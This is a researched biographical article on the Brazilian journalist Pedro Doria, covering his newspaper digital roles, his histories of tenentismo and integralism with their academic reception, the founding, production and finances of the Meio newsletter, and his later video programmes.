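# Pedro Doria: career of a Brazilian journalist, editor and co-founder of Meio

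## Newspaper career at O Estado de S. Paulo and O Globo, to 2016

Pedro Doria is a Brazilian journalist who called himself "both a political and a tech journalist by trade" in an interview with Joseph Lichterman for an online journalism course, *Module 4* (2021). He ran digital operations at two of Brazil's largest daily newspapers, O Estado de S. Paulo and O Globo, and during his newspaper years he edited foreign news as well as websites. In October 2016 he launched the news company Meio with his business partner, Vitor Conceição. He has also written books on Brazilian history.

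O Estado de S. Paulo, which Brazilians call Estadão, has appeared in São Paulo since 1875. Barthelemy (2011), in *Estadão bets on a stronger brand for the future*, reported that it averaged 250,089 copies a day in 2010 and ranked it fourth in the country by circulation. O Globo is a Rio de Janeiro daily owned by Grupo Globo (Organizações Globo in the years this section covers), which also controls the Globo television network and CBN, a news radio network.

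### Online communities and a paid blog

Doria was running online communities before Brazilian newspapers had websites. Most of what is known about this period comes from Doria himself. The journalism researcher Mendes (2012), in *O lugar complexo do leitor no jornalismo contemporâneo*, printed an interview she recorded with him in O Globo's newsroom on 14 December 2011. He told her he had managed online communities since 1991, though elsewhere in the interview he said he had been online since 1989. He had been the system operator, or "sysop", of a bulletin board system, a computer that people dialled into by telephone to exchange messages, and had also administered a mailing list.

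By his own account, Doria was the first journalist in Brazil to earn money from a blog. It started at NoMínimo, a Brazilian online magazine, but for nearly all its life it was a personal site, separate from the newspapers that employed him. He recalled that by 2002 or 2003 a single post could draw a hundred comments, and that he spent half of his blogging time talking to readers there. He told Mendes that the blog lasted eight years, though an article she drew from the same interview gives seven. He won two prizes for it, one of them from the BOBs, the international blog awards of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. By his count, he was the second Brazilian to win there.

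He thought this history set him apart from his colleagues, and joked that it had left a character flaw in his training as a journalist. Most reporters of his generation, he said, had learned to speak to the public from a pedestal and never learned to speak with it.

### Estadão and Stanford

*O novo site de O Globo e a guinada de autoridade* (Mendes, 2013) gives the best dated outline of his newspaper posts. Doria was first a columnist at Folha de S.Paulo, Estadão's main rival in the city. He then moved to Estadão, where he edited the international section and later became editor-in-chief of digital platforms (he gives the title as "digital content"). He returned to Rio, his home city, in March 2011, after almost five years in São Paulo and a year at Stanford University, which places his move to São Paulo in 2005 or 2006.

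The Stanford year was a John S. Knight Fellowship, which gives working journalists an academic year of independent study and special seminars. Doria was one of two Knight Latin American Fellows among the nine foreign fellows that Stanford Report, the university's news service, announced for 2008–09. His stated subject was "democracy and its pressures around the world". JSK Journalism Fellowships' *Class of 2009* lists him as a technology columnist and writer at Estadão at the time. Mendes dates the stay from August 2008 to June 2009.

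Neither Stanford listing includes an editorship, so he probably held both of his senior posts at Estadão in the 21 months between his return from California and his move to O Globo. No source dates the posts directly.

Estadão was an awkward place for a blogger. Mendes recalls that in 2008 the newspaper ran advertisements in which a monkey played a blogger many people thought was a genius. By August 2011, five months after Doria moved to O Globo, management was speaking differently. Silvio Genesini, the chief executive of Grupo Estado, told Barthelemy that the main strategy was to use print and online content together to strengthen the brand.

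While at Estadão, Doria redesigned its website. He thought it looked like every other Brazilian news portal, with tall blocks of headlines stacked in the same places, and he turned to European newspapers for a different layout. One column held important stories (hard news) and the other held interesting ones (softer stories).

### The 2011 redesign of O Globo's website

O Globo made Doria its executive director of digital platforms in March 2011 and gave him a similar task. The new site went live that November. The project is the best documented of his newspaper career and gives a fair idea of what a digital editor did in a Brazilian print newsroom in those years. Much of the job was management, including salaries and software.

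By Doria's account, the company had treated O Globo's old site at different times as the site of the newspaper, of Infoglobo (the subsidiary that publishes the newspaper) and of the whole Globo group, and the site's staff had their own bosses. The merger of the web and print staffs began before Doria arrived. The executive editor Orivaldo Perin started it in 2007, and the two teams moved into the same space in 2009, according to Moretzsohn in *O “novo ritmo da redação” de O Globo*. In 2011, managers raised the salaries of web editors to roughly those of their print counterparts, and the print editor of each section took charge of both versions. Doria reasoned that a site represents a newspaper's journalism only when the same people plan both.

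He also wanted the site to sound like O Globo, which meant giving up headlines packed with search keywords. His example was "Livre da quimio", or "Free of chemo", over a photograph of a smiling Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the former president, who had been undergoing cancer treatment. The headline had no useful keyword, but any Brazilian reader knew at once whom it was about. He gave Rio news a strip above the main headlines. He abolished the Plantão, a stream of three-line items that reporters filed through the day, and asked for "living" stories instead. A report on the financial markets would start as a headline in the morning and gain paragraphs until the close. He admitted to doubts about this change and thought the Rio section might need its short items back.

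All of this put traffic at risk, and he said he was losing sleep over it. He changed what he measured, telling Mendes that he would accept fewer visitors if each opened more pages and stayed longer. An attentive reader is worth more to an advertiser and might one day pay for a subscription. He had in mind The New York Times, which had begun that year to charge readers of more than twenty articles a month. About nine in ten readers stayed under the limit, so the newspaper kept most of its advertising audience while charging its most devoted readers.

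Doria expected that about 80 per cent of each day's printed edition would already have appeared online the day before, and that the rest would be exclusive to paper. The weekday newspaper would therefore have to become as rich as the Sunday edition, and the Sunday edition better still. For this the newsroom needed a single publishing system in which a reporter could write a story once and send it to the page, the site and the iPad. The company bought one called News Gate, which staff nicknamed Hell's Gate, a name they still used in 2014.

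The new system's comments tool was very poor. Moderators could not view comments by article and had to search a single queue containing the comments on every article. Doria launched the site without comments, which he told Mendes was the hardest decision of the project. The site launched unfinished because missing November would have meant waiting until after Carnival. When the old platform went offline, all the reader comments on O Globo's site were lost. Doria said someone in the technology department had decided this without telling him.

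Mendes doubted that bad software explained everything. Before the redesign, she saw 100 to 300 comments on a typical story. She saw 20 to 30 in the first weeks afterwards and, months later, still only about 100. On 23 November 2011, only three of the seven main stories accepted comments. A section that had printed readers' own articles beside the newspaper's editorials was permanently gone. She connected these losses with a promotional video and a set of editorial principles from the same year, both of which stressed the authority of professional journalists, and concluded that O Globo was giving readers a subordinate role again.

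Doria denied any change of attitude and was visibly annoyed by the suggestion. He attributed the drop to readers having to register again and to traffic always falling between December and Carnival. He said he wanted a system like the one on the technology site Slashdot, where readers rate one another's comments and a commenter's accumulated score, called karma, determines how prominently later comments appear. Mendes found him sincere. Her counts are informal, and she grants that some discussion was moving to social networks anyway. But a faulty comments tool does not explain the end of the readers' articles, and Doria himself chose the new rule against nicknames, which he defended as a way to get better conversation. On balance, her reading seems right about the newspaper, though not about Doria's intentions.

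### Executive editor

By 2014 Doria was executive editor, responsible for the website. In March of that year O Globo announced a "new rhythm" for its newsroom, which would publish online first and in print afterwards. Two months later O Globo launched a second redesign of its site. Doria wrote in the newspaper that the change this time was first in how the newsroom worked and only then in the design.

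The newsroom's schedule moved hours earlier. Section editors, who used to arrive from nine, now came in at seven and met an executive editor at eight to plan the site. Meetings at noon and four o'clock dealt with print, and the front page closed at seven in the evening. Each main section was to offer the home page something new about every two hours, which Doria called a recommendation. Moretzsohn, who interviewed him and sat in on a planning meeting in July 2014, describes him at a screen turned on its side, following how many people were reading each story on the home page and comparing that with the previous month's average for the same position. The group he called the brain of the operation sat near him, watched what was circulating online and decided which stories would go to the site, Facebook, Twitter or Instagram.

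Doria applied the timetable to political reporting as well. Congress is empty early in the morning, but he argued that a reporter could call a deputy's mobile phone with a well-chosen provocation and get a statement that set the agenda for the day. He predicted that within a year Brasília would be producing fresh news by nine or ten o'clock.

This seems at odds with Doria's insistence in 2011 that quality mattered more than haste. He said that he did not pressure anyone to be fast, since reporters already wanted to be first, and that he did not punish mistakes. But reporters had other incentives to publish quickly. Sections of O Globo competed with the group's other newsrooms for links on its portal, globo.com, which could suddenly take a story from 200 readers to thousands. Staff told Moretzsohn that some reporters filed little more than a headline to secure an earlier timestamp, then wrote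 the story afterwards. They also said that print still had more prestige and won most of the internal prizes.

The sharpest complaints were about workload. Twelve people left in March 2014, some by choice, and the newspaper hired 22; Doria said the payroll had grown by a million reais. But reporters were now shooting video and preparing graphics without extra pay, and during that year's World Cup teams worked for weeks without a day off. Interviewees spoke of colleagues crying and falling ill. These accounts come from a handful of people, most of them anonymous, but Doria did not really dispute that the work had become more concentrated, with fewer pauses. He regarded this as the nature of the internet.

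Doria was part of the leadership at both newspapers, but these titles are narrower than the usual summary of his career. Brazil Forum's *Pedro Doria*, a speaker biography, credits him with having led both newsrooms. His senior post at Estadão, however, covered digital content, and at O Globo he was one of several executive editors. Ascânio Seleme was the director of the newsroom when the 2011 site launched. Doria still held his O Globo post in July 2014, and by October 2016 he had started Meio.

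### The columns

His columns are harder to date than his jobs. His technology column at Estadão was running by early 2008, when Stanford chose its fellows, but it probably did not continue after he became a director at a competing newspaper in 2011. *Newsletters de jornalismo* (Faria and Souza, 2019) lists him as a columnist for O Globo, Estadão and CBN at the same time, so he probably wrote for Estadão in two separate periods, the second after he left O Globo's management.

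The pairing of O Globo with CBN is less surprising, because the group often shares its commentators. Miriam Leitão, for instance, has written a column in O Globo since 1991 and comments on the economy for two of the group's television channels, according to Media Ownership Monitor's *O Globo*. Doria was working for both outlets by June 2019, when Faria and Souza presented their paper. Brazil Forum's more recent biography lists a weekly column for O Globo and CBN but none for Estadão. If that list is complete, his Estadão column ended after mid-2019.

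## Books on Brazilian history and politics

Doria also writes history for general readers. Editora Record published his *Tenentes* in 2016 and credits him in its author note with six other books. Planeta published *Fascismo à brasileira* ("Brazilian-style fascism") in São Paulo in 2020. He also wrote *Manual para a Internet*, *1565* and *1789*. Brazil Forum calls his histories best-sellers but gives no sales figures.

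### The earlier histories

*1565* is about how the Portuguese founded Rio de Janeiro that year while fighting the French and their indigenous allies for control of Guanabara Bay. *1789* is about the Minas conspiracy. Educated men in Minas Gerais, a gold-mining province of colonial Brazil, planned an uprising to separate Minas and Rio from the Portuguese empire. The authorities discovered the plot before the rebels could act, imprisoned the leaders and tried them for disloyalty to the Crown.

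Doria's 252-page *Tenentes* ("Lieutenants") covers tenentismo, the armed revolts by young Brazilian army officers in the 1920s (Ramos, *Tenentismo às avessas*, 2026). Officers at the Copacabana fort in Rio rebelled on 5 July 1922 and lost within two days. On the same date in 1924, rebels rose in São Paulo and held the city for about three weeks while federal artillery shelled it. The publisher Record released the book on 5 July 2016, the anniversary of both revolts.

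Doria's subtitle, *A guerra civil brasileira* ("The Brazilian civil war"), states his main claim. In Record's synopsis, the case for it rests on the scale of the violence. Bombs fell on Rio and São Paulo, destroying homes and factories. There were rapes and executions in wealthy neighbourhoods in broad daylight. A governor spent days under siege, with improvised trenches at his palace gates, and aircraft came close to killing two presidents. "Civil war" is a fair description of São Paulo in 1924 but too strong for the brief rising of 1922.

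The lieutenants' reputation mattered long after the fighting. Getúlio Vargas, who ruled Brazil from 1930 to 1945, came to power leading a group of dissident elites. Ramos explains that they wanted to use the lieutenants' prestige to legitimise their coup.

The publisher Record advertises *Tenentes* as a story told "in the form of a thriller" with "not a single iota of fiction". It also emphasizes Doria's experience as a reporter. Its author note mentions the Esso prize, a Brazilian journalism award, which a team he led at O Globo won in 2012 for best contribution to the press.

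### Integralism

In *Fascismo à brasileira*, Doria turned to the 1930s and integralism, the Brazilian fascist movement that Plínio Salgado founded in 1932 as the Ação Integralista Brasileira (AIB, or Brazilian Integralist Action). Leandro Pereira Gonçalves and Odilon Caldeira Neto, historians at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora, published a book on the movement the same year as Doria's, *O fascismo em camisas verdes* ("Fascism in green shirts"). They discussed it with Sombini (2020) just before its release, in the Folha de S.Paulo article *Como ideias fascistas da década de 1930 permanecem vivas na era Bolsonaro*.

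By their estimate, the AIB had about 200,000 followers in the 1930s. Salgado met Mussolini in Rome in 1930. His followers wore green shirts, saluted with a raised right arm and the word "Anauê", and used the Greek letter sigma as their emblem. Their motto was "God, fatherland and family".

Salgado adapted European fascism to Brazil, most visibly on race. The integralists praised a "Brazilian race" formed by mixture, whereas the Nazis preached racial purity. Prominent black members included João Cândido, who had led a naval mutiny in 1910. Gonçalves sees a strategic reason for this, since the movement became a political party and black Brazilians could vote. The movement also recruited women, who could vote too, but limited them to work it regarded as an extension of their role at home. Gonçalves still calls the movement racist. After the Second World War, integralists pointed to their black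 members as proof that nobody could associate them with Nazism.

Salgado supported the 1937 coup, in which Vargas made himself dictator, because Vargas had promised him the education ministry. Vargas never gave it to him and closed the AIB along with the country's other parties. In 1938 armed integralists stormed the president's residence in Rio but failed to overthrow Vargas. Salgado went into exile in Portugal the next year. He returned in 1945 and founded a party that never did well in elections.

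*Brazilian Fascism* (Pacheco, 2024) recounts that Integralists later took part in the 1964 coup, which began two decades of military rule, and joined the party that supported the regime. After Salgado died in 1975, the movement broke up into small rival groups, some of which became involved with skinheads and neo-Nazis in São Paulo in the late 1980s. One such group claimed responsibility for a petrol-bomb attack on Christmas Eve 2019 against Porta dos Fundos, a Rio production company that had made a comedy special with a gay Jesus.

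### The comparison with Bolsonarism

Bolsonarism is the political movement around Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who won the presidency in 2018 and governed from 2019 to 2022. The movement copied some elements of integralism directly. In November 2019, Aliança pelo Brasil, a party Bolsonaro was trying to found, used the integralist motto in a Twitter post.

In June 2020 seven professors at the University of São Paulo made a similar argument in Folha, using the same phrase as Doria's title. In *Por que assistimos a uma volta do fascismo à brasileira?*, Singer, Dunker and colleagues (2020) wrote that the Brazilian far right was updating a national fascist tradition that went back to Salgado. They saw that tradition in the far right's religious fundamentalism, defence of the patriarchal family and cult of violence. They began with Bolsonaro's proposal, at a cabinet meeting that April,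 to arm the population.

Doria covered integralism and Bolsonarism in one book for a mass readership. Pacheco describes it as a history of fascism in Brazil intertwined with Bolsonaro's rise, though she does not list the parallels or differences he draws. The subtitle, the clearest statement of his thesis, calls integralism "the largest far-right movement in the country's history" and says the book explains how it formed and what it "illuminates" about Bolsonarism.

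This claim is fairly modest, since studying one movement can help people understand another even if the second did not descend from the first. The word "largest" also suggests that Doria separates the two. Bolsonaro won more than 57 million votes in 2018, so integralism can be the largest only if Bolsonarism is something looser than a movement with uniforms and formal members. But the subtitle is weak evidence of Doria's view, because a publisher may well have shaped it.

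### Academic criticism

Gabriela Santi Pacheco, a researcher at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, criticised the book in *Tempo e Argumento*, a Brazilian history journal. She gave it one paragraph in a review praising *Fascism in Brazil*, the updated English edition of Gonçalves and Caldeira Neto's book. She first acknowledged that Doria's commercial publisher had given his book a wide circulation, that the book had helped to make people aware of integralism, and that it could prompt critical thinking about Brazilian politics.

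She objected that Doria describes settings and emotions instead of studying his sources in depth, and that his tone falls somewhere between literature and journalism, which brings the book close to a novel. In her view, he blurs fact and fiction and so treats a sensitive subject superficially. She added that the book promotes a liberal agenda.

The point about style is easy to believe, since Record had promoted *Tenentes* for much the same qualities. Blurring fact and fiction is a far more serious charge, and Pacheco gives no example of an invented scene or a misused document. A vivid scene may rest on good evidence, such as letters, memoirs or police files. A critic would have to compare Doria's scenes with his sources to show that they lack such support.

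Pacheco also gives no examples to support the political charge. In Brazil, "liberal" usually means believing in individual rights and free markets, and it often distinguishes a writer from both the left and the far right. Gonçalves counts anti-liberalism among the constant features of integralism, along with corporatism (organising society by occupation under the state), militarism and anticommunism. A liberal writing about integralism will therefore probably defend liberalism. That would be a fault in the history if it led Doria to omit something or make an error, but Pacheco does not say it did.

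Her comparison of the authors' expertise is more convincing. Gonçalves wrote his doctoral thesis on Salgado, Caldeira Neto wrote his on a later far-right party, and their book draws on nearly twenty years of research. Doria came to the subject as a journalist. Gonçalves and Caldeira Neto's book is more reliable on the history of integralism.

The two books are closer in form, however, than her contrast suggests. Gonçalves told Sombini that he and Caldeira Neto wanted to reach readers outside universities. The television journalist Octávio Guedes wrote the preface to their Brazilian edition, and Athaides (2022) called this choice unconventional in *O integralismo entre o passado e o presente*. Pacheco concedes that the English edition has no explanatory notes, references or theoretical discussion, so its readers cannot trace individual claims to their sources and have to trust the authors'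 scholarship.

### Is Bolsonarism a continuation of integralism?

Gonçalves and Caldeira Neto were cautious about Bolsonaro when they spoke to Folha in July 2020. Caldeira Neto saw elements of historical fascism in Bolsonarism, including a charismatic, authoritarian leader at its centre. He also thought integralism had shaped Brazilian anticommunism as a whole by giving it a conspiratorial story and the idea of ridding the country of undesirable people. If so, integralist ideas could reach Bolsonaro's supporters without any of them joining an integralist group.

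But he saw large differences too. Bolsonarism places great value on the individual, whom the integralists wanted to subordinate to the nation. Caldeira Neto linked this emphasis to prosperity theology, the neo-Pentecostal teaching that God rewards believers with wealth. Bolsonaro's supporters also celebrate American nationalism, which would have been unthinkable for Salgado's militants. Caldeira Neto called Bolsonarism a jumble of Brazilian far-right ideas and international trends, and thought the radical right in the United States might help explain it. Gonçalves said it was very early to treat Bolsonarism as a continuation of 1930s integralism. He saw parallels between the two, but also much that was opposed.

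Neither historian mentioned Doria in the interview. Their warning applies to anyone who thinks Bolsonaro simply resumed Salgado's project, and Doria's subtitle does not commit him to that view. Pacheco does not attribute it to him either, although she was comparing his book with one by the same historians. On this evidence, their warning does not count against his thesis. But if his book left out neo-Pentecostal churches and American influence, it would make the two movements look more alike than they are.

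In October 2021 Caldeira Neto told Brasil de Fato, in *Fascismo está na raiz do bolsonarismo* (2021), that the idea of purifying the nation and persecuting political opponents had long been part of the Brazilian far right's thinking, and that Bolsonarism had not imported it from Donald Trump's agenda. His book with Gonçalves was originally subtitled "from integralism to neo-integralism". The 2022 English edition changed this to "From Integralism to Bolsonarism", and *Fascismo en Brasil* (Gonçalves and Caldeira Neto, 2026) kept the new wording in Spanish. Judging by the subtitles alone, the two historians now connect Salgado to Bolsonaro more directly than Doria did.

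In *Neofascism and the Far Right in Brazil* (2025), Caldeira Neto distinguished neofascist groups from the wider far right. He traced two waves of neofascism, from 1980 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2020, and then devoted a separate chapter to "dialogues" between neofascism and the Brazilian far right. The first wave included neo-integralism, neo-Nazism and Holocaust denial, according to RevDem's 2025 summary of the book. In the second wave, neofascist groups became more professional, adopted new technologies and built links abroad.

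Vieira (2026), in *Bolsonarismo como herdeiro do fascismo e integralismo*, goes further than Doria and calls Bolsonarism an heir of integralism that has recovered and reworked its exclusionary nationalism, anticommunism, moral conservatism, respect for authority and invention of internal enemies. The differences Caldeira Neto described in 2020 challenge this claim more directly than they challenge Doria's claim that integralism "illuminates" Bolsonarism.

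## How the Meio newsletter was founded, produced and financed

On Monday 3 October 2016, three months after *Tenentes* came out, Doria and Vitor Conceição sent the first edition of Meio, a free email newsletter that summarises the morning's news and links to the outlets that reported it. They deliberately launched it the day after the first round of Brazil's municipal elections.

Academic accounts disagree about when Meio was founded. Valadares, a postgraduate student in Brasília who studied the early newsletter in detail, gives 2015 in *Os algoritmos como extensão do jornalista* (2017), while Faria and Souza give both 2016 and 2017. But Valadares also lists the first 40 editions by date, starting on 3 October 2016. His 2015 date may refer to the preparations, since Conceição said the company was developing software before the launch.

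Conceição came from business and technology. In *Newsletter na estratégia de distribuição de conteúdos*, a set of slides from April 2020, he puts his experience in technology and media at 20 years. He had co-founded Bolsa de Mulher, a website for women, and worked for the broadcaster TV Globo and the public relations firm FSB Comunicações. He ran Meio and for years sold its advertising, though Doria admitted that selling was not really his partner's speciality. Doria edited the newsletter, wrote most of it and was its only senior journalist until about the end of 2020.

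### Why email and curation

In his slides, Conceição asked whether a newsletter was really an innovation, and gave four reasons for using email. It works naturally on a phone, creates a habit, gives the publisher a direct relationship with readers, and leaves the publisher in control of its audience. The last reason matters most to a small company, because a publisher owns its email list but can lose the readers it finds through Facebook when Facebook changes what it shows people.

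One of his models was the newsletter Andrew Ross Sorkin started at The New York Times in 2001, when he was 24. Conceição credited it with making Sorkin one of the newspaper's most influential journalists.

The founders also decided to curate news, selecting, summarising and linking to other outlets' reporting instead of producing their own. Doria saw the fragmentation of information as one of society's great problems because it prevented the dialogue that democracy needs. Conceição gave a more practical reason in an email to Valadares in August 2017. He said that the main problem in digital journalism was organising the excess of information, and that a company as small as Meio could contribute more by reading across what others had published than by adding to it. But he planned to produce original journalism in the long run.

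Doria had just left a large newsroom and did not want to build a small copy of one. He said that many journalists who start companies imitate the big organisations where they made their careers.

### How the team made each edition

The work began with Monitor, Meio's Python program. In 2017 it gathered more than 3,000 articles and 10,000 tweets a day from over 400 sources, then sorted and ranked them. Conceição called the ranking algorithms very simple. When someone on the team marked an article as relevant, a bot named Pauteiro, after the newsroom job of planning the day's stories, alerted the others. A team of three chose what to include, summarised it and added the links.

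Conceição described Meio as a technology company that does journalism, but Faria and Souza reported that the founders wanted to show that a journalist could curate news better than an algorithm. The two descriptions are compatible, because software narrowed down the news and people made the final choice.

An off-the-shelf mailing program called Sendy then sent the newsletter. Conceição explains in his slides how such mailings work. For each address on the list, the program loads the template, replaces every link with one that passes through the publisher's server, inserts a tiny image and hands the message to the sending service. When a reader opens the email, the image loads and the server records the opening. When the reader clicks a link, the server records the click and forwards the reader to the article. The program disables a subscription if the address permanently rejects the message,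 and tries again later if the fault is temporary.

Meio's newsletter goes out to one reader after another, so sending it to a long list takes time. By 2021, Meio started sending at 7 a.m., and readers at the end of the queue sometimes received their copy at 8:00 or 8:30.

The newsletter appeared from Monday to Friday and had the same four sections from the start. Doria explained in *Module 4* that a publication's choice of topics must be based on a view of the world. "Poder" (power) covered national politics and the economy. "Viver" (living) ranged from health and sport to climate change, cities and new kinds of family. The culture section covered films, books, music and whatever was popular on Netflix. "Cotidiano Digital" (everyday digital life) covered only the technology news that affected ordinary users, such as a change to WhatsApp or an antitrust case against a large technology company.

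Meio alternated short news summaries with quotations from newspaper columnists, so that readers got some analysis along with the facts. It promised that each edition would take less than eight minutes to read. Politics usually came first and sometimes filled half the edition, but during the pandemic the "Viver" section often opened it instead.

### Valadares's count of sources

Valadares went through the 40 editions from 3 October to 29 November 2016 to measure how many sources such a small team could use. He counted each source once per edition, however many links it received. He found 273 distinct sources (his appendix lists 272) and a mean of 16.5 per edition, with a range from 9 in the first edition to 29 on 8 November.

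He measured how much the number varied by dividing the standard deviation, 3.87, by the mean. This coefficient of variation was 23.5 per cent, which he classed as medium. He took it as a sign of flexibility, since the team could use more sources on busy days and fewer on quiet ones.

His daily figures do not support that explanation very well. The count of 29 sources was for the day Americans voted for president, and the lowest count, 11, was for the next morning, after Donald Trump had been elected. A single major story may need fewer links than a day of scattered news.

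Valadares also called his sample random, although he had taken the first 40 editions in order, when the team was still learning the job. He then used the central limit theorem, a result about random samples, to extend his findings to the more than 200 editions published by then. The average number of sources rose from 13.9 in the first ten editions of the sample to 18.2 in the last ten. His mean therefore describes Meio's first two months well but is a poor guide to later editions.

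Here too, "source" has a loose meaning. The figure of 273 counts the places where links led, and the number of news organisations was much smaller. Nearly a quarter of the entries in the appendix are pages or channels on Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Instagram and the blogging site Medium. CNN appears three times, and Netflix and Google Translate are also listed.

Valadares did not compare Meio with a similar team working without Monitor, so the study does not measure how much the software helped. The claim that it made three people so productive comes only from Conceição. It is plausible, since three people could hardly look through 3,000 articles every morning without the software.

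### Subscribers and advertisers

Meio was free for about its first year and a half. In mid-2018 it added a premium subscription, which Faria and Souza describe. Paying readers received the newsletter before everyone else, an advantage given the queue. They also got a Saturday edition with longer articles, mostly about culture, and access to a test version of Monitor that ranked stories by popularity in real time.

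Conceição saw the business as a funnel. People found Meio on social networks, visited the site and registered for the free newsletter, and some then became paying subscribers. The free edition was meant to extend Meio's reach and build loyalty, and the paid one had to be exclusive and better. In April 2020 he reported 95,000 subscribers and said that 35 per cent opened a typical edition. The average for media and publishing newsletters was about 22 per cent, according to the mailing company Mailchimp.

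A year later, in *Module 4*, Doria put the list at 115,000 to 120,000 and said that 7 to 8 per cent of subscribers paid. The price was R$10 a month or R$100 a year. He did not give the income, but his figures allow an estimate:

- Seven per cent of 115,000 is 8,050 paying readers, and 8 per cent of 120,000 is 9,600.
- If all 8,050 paid by the year, each contributed R$8.33 a month, for a total of about R$67,000.
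- If all 9,600 paid by the month, the total was R$96,000.

If no subscriber had a discount, subscriptions probably brought in between R$67,000 and R$96,000 a month before taxes and payment fees, or roughly US$13,000 to US$19,000 at the exchange rate Doria used.

Doria believed that many of these readers were paying for the Saturday edition, which he usually wrote himself, and that others paid because they considered journalism important. He said that Meio lost fewer subscribers than most Brazilian publications whose figures he knew, but he gave no rate.

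More than nine in ten readers paid nothing, and Meio sold advertising aimed at them. Doria did not disclose what it earned. In October and November 2020, advertisers returned in greater numbers than ever before, and Doria said this gave Meio the money to hire. A second editor took over most of the daily writing. Meio also hired a video journalist, as Doria was spending more time on video, and a saleswoman who knew how to approach advertising agencies. It was also recruiting a specialist in audience growth.

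The partners were also preparing to raise money from investors, mainly to enlarge the free list. Doria did not name an amount, and no source confirms that the investment went ahead. The latest dated subscriber figure is the one he gave in 2021. The latest staff figure, Conceição's team of three, is from August 2017 and is out of date because of later hires.

Meio's list was not large by Brazilian standards. Inbox Collective's *The News Might Be the Most Successful Newsletter You’ve Never Heard Of* reports that The News, another Brazilian newsletter company, has two million active subscribers and more than 30 staff. Meio has since expanded beyond email. In June 2026 Canal Meio (2026) advertised a free daily newsletter, a YouTube channel, podcasts and online courses. Canal Meio's app, *Meio Premium*, offers political analysis, documentaries and programmes that the company says it makes with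 its subscribers' support.

### Curation and the journalism it depends on

The strongest argument for curation is that it costs less than original reporting. Three people could not have reported on Congress, climate change, cinema and technology every day, but they could read the journalists who did and give subscribers a useful selection.

Valadares argued that everyone gained from this, because the outlets that Meio linked to reached more readers for free. He did not measure the traffic, and neither founder gave figures, although Meio could have measured it, since mailing of the kind Conceição describes records every click. Conceição quotes Mailchimp's average click rate for media newsletters as 4.62 per cent. At that rate, about 4,400 people on a list of 95,000 would click on at least one link, which is a few hundred visits for each of 16 or 17 sources. Meio's readers were keener than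 average, so the true number may have been higher, but a newsletter that promises to inform people in eight minutes gives most of them little reason to click. The traffic was probably a small benefit for a national newspaper.

Choosing among other people's articles also leaves plenty of room for opinion. Faria and Souza read the editions published between the two rounds of the 2018 presidential election, when Jair Bolsonaro faced Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party. The edition of 8 October, just after the first round, seemed neutral to them, but in later editions they found direct criticism of Bolsonaro and none of Haddad. A special edition on the day of the run-off opened with news that the gap between the candidates had narrowed, then ran a series of columns against Bolsonaro. The next day the editors published a note about defending democracy and press freedom, which Faria and Souza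 read as clear disappointment with the result.

Faria and Souza did not compare this selection with what Brazilian columnists were writing at the time. If most columnists opposed Bolsonaro, even a representative sample would have leaned against him. The editors' note is better evidence because in it the editors were speaking for themselves. Faria and Souza's conclusion that journalists who curate can take sides is fair, and it qualifies the impartiality they say Meio aimed for.

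Valadares warned that small teams that rely on software also mean weaker labour protections for journalists and could make the profession precarious in the long run. He offered no evidence about contracts or pay at Meio, but the concern was reasonable in Brazil at the time. Maurício and Almeida (2020), in *Empreendimentos jornalísticos digitais e o interesse público no Brasil*, interviewed 12 journalists who had started digital news projects and found that many in the field had become entrepreneurs because traditional outlets had dismissed them. Some projects depended on volunteers, and one founder described editing a story on his phone in a bakery because nobody else was free. Meio was not among the projects they studied, and its hiring after 2020 suggests that it was doing better than many of them.

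The same decline threatens curation more directly. Maurício and Almeida report that the circulation of Brazil's ten largest printed newspapers fell by 46 per cent between 2014 and 2018, and that newsrooms were shrinking. Valadares lists Folha, O Globo and Estadão first among Meio's sources. If newspapers like these employ fewer reporters, Monitor may still find thousands of articles a day, but fewer of them will contain original reporting.

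Meio began to publish more original work. In January 2021 it launched a weekly newsletter with Agência Pública, a Brazilian investigative journalism organisation, in which the journalist Natalia Viana recalled working with Julian Assange on the leaked American diplomatic cables in 2010. Viana had approached Meio because of its experience with email. LatAm Journalism Review's *Pop-up newsletter uses narration to tell the story of a Brazilian journalist* (2021) reported that the series had almost 5,000 subscribers after three of its six planned episodes. Some episodes had open rates above 60 per cent. Conceição said they took between 9 and 14 minutes to read, about as long as Meio's Saturday editions, and that clicks on the last links in those editions showed people were reaching the end.

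## Video programmes, podcasts and columns on politics and AI, 2020 to 2026

Doria had begun to move into video by early 2021. By 2026 he was appearing in several of Meio's programmes, which the company also released as podcasts.

### The programmes

Ponto de Partida ("Starting point") is Doria's political commentary. Canal Meio's *Ponto de Partida* (2026) describes it as a weekly column that analyses and explains national politics, but by April 2026 videos came out on Mondays and Wednesdays. On Fridays, Doria replied to viewers' comments in a longer edition called Ponto de Partida React. He was joined by a colleague, either Yasmim Restum, who picked the comments for the 24 April edition, or Luiza Silvestrini. The column of Monday 27 April lasted 12 minutes, and the React editions before and after it lasted 37 minutes each.

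Doria presents Pedro+Cora, a technology programme, with Cora Rónai on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Canal Meio's *Pedro + Cora* (2026) calls both veterans of technology reporting. They discuss the week's news and new products, and interview people whose lives digital technology has changed. With Ponto de Partida, this gave Doria a programme every weekday.

He also takes part in Central Meio, a group discussion of the day's news. On 20 May 2026 he, Silvestrini and Flávia Tavares talked to one of Meio's columnists about a presidential poll published that day. Another edition from the same period ran for an hour and 41 minutes.

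Ponto de Partida seems to have been a video series before it was a podcast. Rephonic's *Ponto de Partida*, an undated page of podcast statistics, includes a three-year-old review from a listener who was pleased with the podcast but thought it had taken too long to appear. The same page lists it as 14th among politics podcasts on Apple's Brazilian charts and 156th overall. DMT Palestras, an agency that markets Doria's lectures, says he has more than 175,000 followers on X and 120,000 on Instagram.

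### Liberalism and the 2026 election

Much of his commentary in 2026 was about the presidential election. The main candidates were President Lula, of the Workers' Party (PT), and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair Bolsonaro's eldest son. On 27 March Doria and Restum discussed whether the political centre had any room between the two candidates, in an episode whose introduction called the centre "asphyxiated" (Canal Meio, 2026). Ratinho Junior, the governor of Paraná, was out of the race, and the PSD, a large centrist party, was hesitating between Ronaldo Caiado, a conservative, and Eduardo Leite, a liberal. Caiado eventually stood.

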